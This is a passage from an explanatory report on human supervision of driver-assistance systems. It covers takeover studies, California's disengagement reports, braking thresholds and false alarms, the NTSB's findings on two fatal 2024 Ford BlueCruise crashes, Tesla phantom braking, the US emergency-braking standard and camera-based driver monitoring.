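The developer usually runs the simulation and has an interest in the result, since a replay that shows no contact makes the software look better and the human look worse. Waymo's models of human behaviour are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the events with different assumptions. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the company with the detailed records needed for a good evaluation also has a stake in the outcome. They think a company's own analysis can still be valid,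 but they want the company to disclose its definitions and assumptions and, where feasible, let others replicate the work.

Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) write in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that Waymo tests its simulator's assumptions on a closed course and does not rely on simulation alone to decide whether its cars are ready. Another test would be to replay in the simulator moments when the supervisor did not intervene. Because the real outcome is known, an outside auditor could hide it from the engineers and check how often the simulation predicts it correctly. This would work best for tense moments, such as cut-ins and hard braking ahead, because an empty road is easy to predict.

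### The reasons drivers give

Drivers who use automation in their own cars often take over for reasons that have little to do with avoiding a crash. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) had Porsche employees commute for a week in cars that controlled their own speed, slowing for curves, speed limits and traffic, while the drivers steered. After each intervention, the drivers recorded a voice note explaining it, so the researchers did not have to guess the reason from the car's data.

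The 17 drivers whose data the researchers kept intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes. Giving each driver equal weight, the reasons were as follows:

| Reason | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic situations the system could not handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong information from sensors or maps | 12.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Other or unknown | 3.7% |

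Supervisors most often wanted a different speed on a straight road, usually slightly above the limit. Others wanted to go through a roundabout faster, or to accelerate before the sign for a higher limit. The system's information was wrong when, for example, it mistook parked cars for traffic ahead or failed to detect vehicles ahead.

The preference figure overstates strict takeovers, because drivers made many of these adjustments with the speed-setting lever, which left the automation in control. The drivers also worked for the manufacturer and already knew the system well. Still, the study shows why the threshold formula describes much everyday driving poorly. The formula assumes that a needless takeover leaves the driver worse off. But a driver who finds the car too slow gains by pressing the accelerator, so C_f is negative and the driver will intervene even when the chance of failure is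 zero.

Drivers who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied with the system, but this held only for interventions in situations it was designed to handle. They seemed to forgive it for not stopping at red lights, which it was not designed to do. The sample was only 17 people, and the correlation doesn't establish whether frequent interventions made drivers dissatisfied or dissatisfied drivers intervened more.

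Distrust can also build up gradually. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, model a driver who keeps comparing the car's driving with their own:

distrust now = distrust a moment ago + sensitivity × difference in driving style + random variation

The difference includes the gap to the vehicle ahead, the speed and whether the driver is running late. The driver takes over when distrust reaches a personal limit. Unlike the threshold rule, which depends only on what is about to happen, this model allows a driver to take over at a safe moment because of what happened in the previous two minutes.

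Zhong and colleagues fitted the model to a simulator experiment in which 48 participants followed another vehicle through roadworks. Drivers took over in 34 of 48 automated scenarios, somewhat more often when the car drove conservatively (19) than when it drove aggressively (15). The experimenters had offered a cash bonus for arriving within three minutes, so impatience probably accounts for some of this. In the model, distrust also tends to grow whenever the car's style differs from the driver's, so nearly everyone would take over on a long enough trip. That prediction seems too strong for people who have grown used to a car that drives a little differently from them.

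In the examples that Zhong and colleagues plot from the experiment, speed dropped sharply during such takeovers, perhaps because drivers switched the automation off with a button and then had to find the accelerator. When the researchers simulated five human-driven cars following behind, the slowdown grew as it spread back through them. A takeover that is harmless to the driver who makes it can therefore raise the risk of a rear-end crash further back.

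The newest and largest collection of takeovers is in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). It covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 models of Level 2 car on real roads, mostly in North America. In 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping, for example at a red light. Many Level 2 systems cannot do these things, so such takeovers are a normal part of using them, neither needless nor evidence that the automation was failing.

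The remaining takeovers mostly happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. To find out what prompts them, Wang and Zhou measured how quickly the gap ahead was closing relative to its length, and compared this with a model of human braking fitted to what drivers did after taking over. Drivers were more likely to take over when the gap was closing faster than the model predicted. At a distance of 30 metres, an extra 0.3 metres per second of closing speed went with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second. This fits the idea that people intervene when the car doesn't brake as they would, though the comparison improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly.

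Some of these interventions were probably needed. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases with signs of danger and found that in 43% the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late, or did not match the video. But the researchers selected cases largely by what happened in the seconds after the takeover, including hard braking and fast steering, so a driver who braked hard in needless panic could be counted among the dangerous cases. Wang and Zhou say they cannot tell from their data what would have happened if the automation had stayed on, so nobody can use the data to calculate the share of needless takeovers.

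### Why disengagement counts are a poor measure of safety

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. The last published reports cover more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Journalists and others used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The measure appeals because disengagements are common, whereas serious crashes are so rare that a company would need hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference.

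The illustrative example shows that the number of takeovers mostly measures the supervisor's caution. When the automation became ten times better, total takeovers fell by only 7%, from about 1,090 to 1,009. Halving the needless takeovers with the same software would have reduced the total by 46%.

It also rewards the wrong behaviour. A company can improve its figures by telling test drivers to wait longer before intervening, which leads to more missed interventions. It can also choose easier roads. Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, argued that the reports were pushing companies to do this (Jalopnik, *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*). He added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over just as a courtesy to other road users. He thought even a well-trained and attentive person could hardly avoid touching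 the wheel on sufficiently complex streets (GM Authority, *GM Cruise Co-Founder and CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time for New AV Safety Metric*, 2020).

Vogt had an obvious interest in playing down the figures, as did Waymo, which dismissed them in the same year. But a DMV spokesman also told Claims Journal that they were not meant for comparing companies (*California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate*, 2020). Lin and colleagues, who have no commercial stake, reach the same conclusion. They argue that a disengagement is not the same as unsafe driving, and that the number of disengagements depends on where a company tests and what it chooses to log.

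California's definition of a disengagement covered failures of the technology and cases in which safe operation required the test driver to take over, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. This left companies room to judge which takeovers were required. One company might report every precautionary takeover while another reported only those that its own simulation showed to be necessary, and both could claim to be following the rule.

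California dropped disengagement reports in the regulations it adopted in April, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no "meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must instead report takeovers in response to a system failure, which the department describes as a malfunction or degradation that stops the automation from driving reliably. The rules as proposed in February also covered hard braking, which a company can identify from the car's speed without judging whether the braking was necessary.

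Limiting the reports to system failures excludes most needless takeovers, but it may also exclude some necessary ones. In Waymo's four simulated right-turn collisions, the software was running normally but would have turned across the path of a passing car, and a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

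## False alarms and needless braking by the vehicle

A supervisor decides on the spot whether something worrying justifies a takeover, but engineers decide years in advance how strong the evidence of a hazard must be before the car warns the driver or brakes. If the threshold is low, the car brakes for shadows and road signs, while a high threshold means it may drive into a stopped vehicle at full speed, as two Fords did within eight days of each other in 2024.

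### From the sensors to the brakes

Both Fords were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es, with a camera at the top of the windscreen and radar units behind the bumpers. From the NTSB's description, their path from detection to braking runs roughly as follows:

1. The radar measures the distance to an object and how fast the gap is closing. The camera picks out shapes, such as vehicles and lane lines.
2. Software combines the two sets of data, a step called fusion, and works out which vehicle, if any, is in the car's path.
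3. It gives the detection a confidence score from 0 to 5.
4. Automatic emergency braking requires a 5. The forward collision warning, a chime with a message on the instrument panel, has no minimum score, although Ford says that it also depends on how certain the system is.

Stationary vehicles are hard to identify by radar because everything stationary approaches a moving car at the same speed, so the echo from a stopped car can look much like one from a sign or a bridge. Manufacturers may therefore delay or rule out emergency braking when only the radar has detected a stationary object. The camera has to confirm the object, and cameras do worse at night.

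Speed makes this harder because the car has to decide from further away. With hard braking at 1 g and a fifth of a second for the brakes to build up, a car needs about 40 feet to stop from 30 mph and about 210 feet from 75 mph. At the longer distance, the other vehicle looks smaller, and the software is more likely to misidentify it or place it in the wrong lane.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a fleet of cars detects 100,000 stationary objects, of which 100 are cars stopped in the lane ahead and the rest are signs, bridges and other harmless things. The stopped cars tend to score higher, but the scores overlap.

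| Score needed to act | Stopped cars acted on | Stopped cars missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 95 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 4 or more | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

No row has both few misses and few false alarms. Better sensors would improve every row, but changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

The best row depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose missing a stopped car does 20 times as much harm as one phantom braking. Raising the braking threshold from 3 to 4 prevents 900 phantom brakings and adds 15 misses, which do as much harm as 300 phantom brakings, so the change is worthwhile. Raising it again to 5 prevents only 90 more phantom brakings and adds 30 misses, which do as much harm as 600 phantom brakings, so the threshold should stay at 4.

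A needless warning chime is far less harmful than needless braking, perhaps a tenth as much. A missed warning also does less harm than missed braking, because some drivers would not have reacted in time anyway. If half of drivers would have, each missed warning does as much harm as 10 phantom brakings. Raising the warning threshold from 3 to 4 then prevents harm equivalent to 90 phantom brakings but adds harm equivalent to 150, so the threshold should stay at 3. This is the basic reason for giving warnings a lower threshold than brakes, though it assumes that drivers keep responding to warnings however often they are false.

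### Ford's 65 mph rule

Adaptive cruise control can also brake, more gently and usually earlier than emergency braking. To avoid false alarms, Ford's version ignores stationary vehicles when the Ford is travelling above 65 mph, however high the software's confidence in the detection. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never detected the vehicle moving, so the rule covers a car that had already stopped when the sensors first detected it, but not one that brakes to a halt while the Ford is following it.

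Emergency braking and the collision warning have no such cut-off for vehicles. The owner's manual says that they work up to the car's top speed, though less well in some conditions, including at night. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark. So above 65 mph at night, the driver was probably the only protection against hitting a stopped car.

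A driver had no easy way to learn this. The manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention the 65 mph rule. Cruise control treats a stopped car differently at 64 mph than at 66, so in the terms used for Carl's beliefs about BlueCruise, the car has one more state than the driver can see.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 pm, a 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The NTSB could not determine why, but the driver's drinking may have contributed, as their blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty. The Ford was approaching at just under 75 mph in a 70 mph zone and had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A Chevrolet driver further ahead had come upon the Honda suddenly and changed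 lanes in time.

The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station, shown on the car's central screen. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road, however short, restarted the timer for the next alert. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. He had minor injuries, and the Honda's driver died.

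The emergency braking system was switched on but never requested braking. It is unknown whether the sensors detected the Honda, because the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing. Ford suggested that the crash had cut the module's power.

Besides the driver's distraction and overreliance, the NTSB listed two contributing factors: the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane.

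### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

The second Ford did record what its sensors detected. At 3:16 am it was travelling at about 72 mph on Interstate 95, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis just ahead of the Ford swerved around the two stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers further on.

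| Time before impact | Vehicle in the Ford's path, according to its fused sensor data |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and to the right, probably the Genesis |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | None |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle 26 feet ahead, confidence 0 |

The camera never registered a threat, so the late detection probably came from the radar alone. The software requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second before impact, too late to help, and the NTSB could not tell whether it sounded. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out.

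A lower threshold for emergency braking would have made little difference. Even if the Ford had braked at 1 g from the moment it detected the Elantra, it would have slowed by less than 9 mph before the impact. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking about 1.8 seconds before the impact, when the software was still tracking the Genesis. The threshold may have mattered earlier, if the software received weak echoes from the Elantra and discarded them as clutter, but the stored data can't show this because they cover only the vehicle the software had identified as being ahead.

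The NTSB estimated that the Ford's 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis. A cabin camera image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel, but the monitoring system classified her as watching the road.

According to the NTSB, the driver failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It named her speed and Ford's failure to have BlueCruise limit it as contributing factors. At 45 mph, cruise control could have braked for a stopped car, and emergency braking would have had a better chance of detecting the car in time.

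### Overreliance or mode confusion

The NTSB cited overreliance in both crashes and did not attribute either to mode confusion. It also said unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash.

The evidence for this is better in the San Antonio case. The driver had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and shown in a conversation with Ford that he knew how BlueCruise worked. Investigators never interviewed the Philadelphia driver and could not establish how much experience she had with the car. They inferred overreliance from an earlier alert about looking away and from the way she held the phone, which would have kept further alerts from sounding. She told the police that the car was in "auto drive", which might reflect a false belief about the mode or just be a loose name for BlueCruise.

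The manual left out the 65 mph rule, so neither driver is likely to have known about it. A driver who expected cruise control to brake for a stopped car at 72 mph would have had mode confusion in the broad sense. But there is no evidence that either driver was thinking about whether it would brake, and a correct belief would have helped only if it had made them look up.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

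Engineers can also suppress false alarms by delaying the car's braking. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and so did not predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking, to give a false alarm time to clear or the safety driver time to act, but the driver had been looking at a phone. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid her. Uber later removed the delay.

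Ford's rule and Uber's delay both rely on a person to deal with the hazards the software doesn't act on. An inattentive supervisor does the most damage when one of those hazards appears.

### Phantom braking in Teslas and trucks

Most of the public evidence of needless braking comes from Tesla's cars. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that Model 3 and Model Y cars were slowing suddenly for no reason while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

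By then there were about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, for 695,000 cars. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Those decelerations range from about 0.15 g, which is ordinary braking, to about 0.9 g, which is close to an emergency stop. Some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla issued software updates in early 2022, and incidents eventually became rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

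NHTSA found no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop, and the vehicles behind kept enough distance. This suggests that brief phantom braking by cruise control does little harm on average, and that a manufacturer could therefore use a lower threshold for cruise control than Ford's. But drivers helped keep the harm low by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in a car without a driver. NHTSA also says that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

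A driver who gets used to resting a foot on the accelerator to cancel phantom braking could also cancel braking for a real hazard, as McGee did at Key Largo.

False emergency braking is more serious in a heavy lorry. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for American truckers, reports that the agency NHTSA has been investigating false braking in some Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane. The investigation was still open in late November.

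Meanwhile, NHTSA is investigating Tesla for missing hazards. In March it escalated an inquiry into whether FSD fails to detect when glare, fog or similar conditions have degraded its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of cars involved at about 3.2 million.

### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

In October 2025, other vehicles hit two Teslas that had stopped on American freeways, and both crashes were fatal. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes them, drawing on Electrek, which matched them to redacted reports Tesla had filed with the regulator. On 6 October, at about 9:25 pm, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in a centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. On 31 October, at 3 am, a Ford pickup hit a Tesla that had stopped in the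 middle of a freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

The matched reports do not establish why either car stopped. They suggest that a Level 2 system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the impact, which is the condition for having to report a crash. Phantom braking is one possibility, but the cars in NHTSA's closed investigation slowed down and kept going, so a complete stop would be unusual. The driver may have braked, or the car may have broken down. Some Level 2 systems are also designed to stop the car if the driver ignores repeated alerts, as BlueCruise does when it can't detect the lane lines. A log of who or what requested the braking, and of any alerts beforehand, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

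A car stopped in a fast lane at night, whatever the cause, is the hazard the Fords' systems failed to respond to. If a car stops needlessly and the driver behind is relying on such a system, it may not respond to the stopped car.

### What false alarms teach drivers

False warnings do most of their harm later, when people ignore a real one. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured this effect in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995). They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of true alarms, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most alarms, including real ones. The rest tended to respond to all the alarms or none.

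Applied to the illustrative table, this result favors a high warning threshold over a low one. At a threshold of 3, 95 of 1,095 warnings (9%) are true. Drivers who behaved like the students would respond to 9% of warnings, and so to about eight of the 95 stopped cars detected. At a threshold of 5, 50 of 60 warnings (83%) are true, and drivers would respond to about 42 of the 50 stopped cars detected. The higher threshold would detect about half as many stopped cars, but drivers would respond to about five times as many.

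Real drivers probably fall somewhere in between. Students in a laboratory risk nothing by ignoring an alarm, whereas a driver can check most collision warnings by looking up. Takeover requests are harder to check because the cause may be a failing sensor or a gap in the map, which the driver can't see on the road. A driver who takes over therefore can't easily tell whether the request was needed. After several requests that seemed pointless, the driver may finish an email before responding to the next one.

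People are more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare, even without false alarms. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people briefly viewed road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Drivers on an empty motorway are in a similar position, and each false alarm they check is further evidence to them that nothing is there.

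Drivers may also learn to discount alerts about inattention, even when the alerts are correct. The driver in San Antonio was looking away both times his car alerted him, and the system required only a glance lasting a fraction of a second. Such alerts may have come to seem needless to him if the road had been clear whenever he looked up after earlier ones, though this is speculation about one driver.

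### The US braking standard

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard that would make manufacturers reduce missed hazards. Known as FMVSS 127, it requires emergency braking and collision warnings on all new cars and light trucks:

| Hazard | Speed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, moving or stationary | Up to 62 mph | Avoid the collision completely |
| Vehicle ahead, moving or stationary | 62 to 90 mph | Apply the brakes, with no set reduction in speed |
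| Pedestrian | Up to about 45 mph | Apply the brakes |

The requirements also apply in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

Both Fords were travelling faster than 62 mph, so the standard would only have required them to brake before the impact. The benefit would have depended on how early they braked. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet away, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In the crash data it cites, that drop in speed reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. A car that began braking at 49 feet would also meet the standard as worded, but with almost no benefit.

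Carmakers argue that the standard will cause phantom braking. The industry's main lobby group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, predicted "aggressive and unpredictable braking" in a letter quoted in its *Statement on NHTSA’s rejection of automatic emergency braking petition*. It sued in January 2025 to block the standard, and the case was still pending last month (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters story). The group has an interest in avoiding the cost, but its prediction follows from the table of thresholds if sensors do not improve. The standard includes tests meant to limit false braking, as Jacob (2026) points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, but a handful of test scenes can't reproduce every shadow and bridge that a fleet of cars will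 meet.

When NHTSA adopted the automatic emergency braking standard, it called the technology mature enough to require. But its preliminary tests of 2025 models found that they did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final.

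Those results support the carmakers' claim that the standard is hard to meet, but they cover only missed hazards, not how often cars would brake needlessly. NHTSA has asked for evidence on needless braking and, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, might reconsider the requirements if unexpected braking turns out to be a significant danger. The most useful evidence would be the number of false brakings per million miles at each threshold, together with the number of stopped vehicles the same software missed. Manufacturers could work out both by running the software on recorded drives.

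## Reducing these errors while keeping the supervisor

Many of the errors described so far came from avoidable design choices. Degani's cruise control resumed after ten miles, BlueCruise changes modes at 80 mph, and in Warwickshire a light touch on the wheel switched off the steering without the driver noticing. Carmakers can correct such things in their next models, which is much less work than building a car that needs no supervisor. An attentive supervisor also prevents contacts that a driverless car would have to avoid some other way. Waymo estimates that its test drivers prevented more than half of the contacts its cars would otherwise have had around Phoenix in 2019.

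Each remedy needs its own evidence, because a change that would have helped Anna, who misunderstood which mode the car was in, may not help Ben, who knew the mode but looked away.

### Warnings before the automation reaches its limit

An icon on the instrument panel helps only a driver who looks at it. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) tested an interface that also used sound and touch, and that warned drivers before the automation disengaged.

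Forty people aged 39 to 65 drove a simulated Level 2 car in three weekly sessions. One group had a conventional display. For the other group, a cloud on the instrument panel turned yellow and then large and red as the automation neared a limit, and a message gave the cause and what to do. If the car stopped steering, these drivers heard two falling notes and felt three jerks through the wheel. Three falling notes meant the car had also stopped controlling its speed.

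The first and last drives each lasted half an hour and contained 20 events, four of which suspended some of the automation. The researchers compared how well the two groups drove after each suspension. They also compared the groups' scores for understanding afterwards that the limit existed, where 10 was a fully correct answer.

| Cause of the suspension | Effect of the richer interface on driving | Effect on understanding of the limit |
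|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | Better: 0.3 metres from the lane centre, against 0.43 | No clear difference |
| Sharp bend | No clear difference | Better: 6.2 against 4.3 |
| Traffic jam | No clear difference | Better: 3.8 against 2.0 |
| Missing lane markings | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Drivers who understood a limit better did not drive better when they reached it. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers in fog noticed the cloud in their peripheral vision and reacted without reading anything, whereas in bends they read the message and learned from it but did not control the car any better.

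Missing lane markings matter most here because they produce the more dangerous of Carl's two confusions, in which the car stops steering while the cruise control stays on. The richer interface had no measurable effect, perhaps because its message appeared for only about three seconds. The test was also hard because drivers can't easily see the centre of a lane without markings.

The interface also did not help drivers learn which functions stop and which stay on. In a sharp bend, for example, the cruise control keeps working. On questions about this, both groups averaged between 4 and 6 out of 10, about what guessing would produce.

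Trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale in the group with the richer interface and by a median of zero in the other group. If drivers trust the car more without driving it better, the interface could make overreliance worse. Monsaingeon and colleagues did not report whether the yellow cloud, which meant the car would probably cope, prompted needless takeovers.

Practice helped both groups. On roads without markings, their average distance from the lane centre fell from 1.42 metres on the first drive to 1.07 metres on the last. But by then they had experienced far more suspensions than an owner would in three weeks of ordinary driving.

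### Steering that the driver and the car share

In some cars, lane centring switches off when the driver turns the wheel. In others it stays on while the driver steers within the lane, so a driver passing a wide lorry can move over a little without losing the car's support. This shared steering removes one cause of accidental handovers. It also makes some needless interventions nearly harmless, because the driver adjusts the car's path without ending the automation.

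Defenders of the all-or-nothing design argue that it prevents mode confusion because the wheel never moves by itself when the driver thinks the support is off. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 US owners of cars with one of four Level 2 systems to check whether they understand their cars that way. The study covers the systems as they worked in 2023 and early 2024.

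| System | Lane centring when the driver steers within the lane | Long hands-free driving allowed? | Owners who thought 30 seconds or more was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Switches off | No | 45% |
| GM Super Cruise | Switches off until the car is centred again | On some roads | 34% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | On some roads | 47% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | No | 38% |

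In all four groups, most owners thought their lane centring stayed on while they steered, and only a small minority thought it switched off completely. Most Tesla and GM owners were therefore wrong. After nudging the wheel and relaxing, an owner who believes this may think the car is steering when nobody is. Shared steering fits what people already expect, which is a good reason to prefer it.

Mueller and colleagues also showed the owners videos of a car about to overtake a pickup and trailer. In the most dangerous one, the trailer was swerving in and out of its lane. Owners of shared-steering systems were 29% more likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would steer to one side of their lane, and 48% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. The second difference is small in absolute terms, because only about 10% of the Tesla and GM owners said they would keep their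 hands off. On an empty road, the two groups hardly differed in whether they would hold the wheel.

These results come from a questionnaire, and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in ways unrelated to the steering. The researchers adjusted for some habits, such as how often owners drove hands-free, but could not assign cars at random.

Most customers also don't want shared steering. Between 66% and 76% of each group preferred to let the system handle things on its own, and no more than 18% preferred to be involved in the steering. Shared steering also depends on the driver steering, which a hands-free driver doesn't do. BlueCruise allowed shared steering in both fatal Ford crashes, but according to the NTSB the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems only to have been resting her forearms on it.

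In research cited by the NTSB, Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura made the steering easier for the driver to override, which also made the car wander slightly within its lane. The drivers could feel that the car was imperfect, and they stayed more engaged.

### Fewer modes, and the same rules in every car

Eom and Lee's three-mode cruise control confused drivers less than designs with more modes, but a driver who switches brands could still make mistakes because the rules may differ. In the nine owner's manuals that Kim and colleagues compared, braking always cancels cruise control, but it cancels automatic steering in only five. Pressing the accelerator suspends automatic speed control in about half of them, in some cases only after a long press.

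Kim and colleagues propose that after a takeover request, which they treat as the riskiest moment, the car should always return to fully manual driving and never to an intermediate level. They model this rule on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. The rule would match most drivers' expectations, since over 90% of those surveyed expected to control both speed and steering after such a request.

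Consistency alone would not be enough, however. The car in Gothenburg already followed this rule, but some drivers still expected it to return to Level 2, so a car would also have to make clear that all of its help had ended. Returning to manual also adds a risk, because lane centring no longer keeps the car in its lane if the driver is slow to start steering. That risk seems worth accepting to remove the doubt about who is steering, but nobody appears to have compared the two designs on the road.

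A car can also prevent drivers from turning on a mode where it isn't meant to be used. Level 3 did not switch on when the Gothenburg drivers tried to use it in the wrong place. BlueCruise restricts its hands-free mode to mapped highways, a choice the NTSB praised. Its hands-required mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, so the driver still has to judge whether the road is suitable for that mode.

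Correcting some false beliefs requires training drivers rather than re-engineering the car. Kim and colleagues cite work by Carney and others in which training improved drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control more than experience alone did. But most buyers get little or no explanation when they collect a car, and few read the manual.

### How a camera watches the driver

Driver monitoring is the main remedy for overreliance. Older systems infer attention from the driver's force on the steering wheel, which is weak evidence. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. A camera measures something closer to attention. In the Fords that the NTSB investigated, it worked like this:

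1. A camera on the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates the direction of the gaze from the eyes and the position of the head.
2. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
3. If the gaze stays elsewhere for five seconds, the car shows a message and, in most cases, sounds a chime. A driver who is looking at the instrument panel gets only the message at first, and the chime three seconds later.
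4. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't see the lane lines.

At 75 mph, a car covers about 550 feet in the five seconds before the first alert. The larger flaw was that a single 0.2-second glance at the windscreen reset the timer, so the software treated each long look away as a new event.

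In San Antonio, the software therefore rated the driver attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, has stricter requirements for cars that seek its top rating:

| | Ford Mustang Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
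| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted once they total 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

A car that met these requirements would have classified the San Antonio driver as distracted. Another alert might not have saved anyone, though, since he had already received two in the last half minute and had gone back to the screen.

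The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness in the monitoring software, which missed the driver's probable phone use. NTSB investigators put another person in the same position in an identical car and found that the software could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in the same line of sight. Some drivers also deliberately defeat monitoring, so the IIHS now tries to trick systems when it rates them.

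Monitoring has an advantage over the other remedies because it responds to what drivers do, whatever they believe. It would have alerted both Anna and Ben when they started on their email, without anyone needing to know which of them had mistaken the mode. But a camera can't detect when a driver who is watching the road is thinking about something else. Stricter rules will also produce more alerts on empty roads, where drivers may come to see them as needless.

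### What the NTSB recommended in 2026

In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) issued six recommendations arising from the two Ford crashes.

- **To the US Department of Transportation:** issue guidelines for Level 2 systems. These should cover safety functions that work together, designs that keep drivers engaged, complacency and misuse, and top speeds that match what the system can handle (H-26-1).
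- **To NHTSA:** require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of crashes that it must report (H-26-2).
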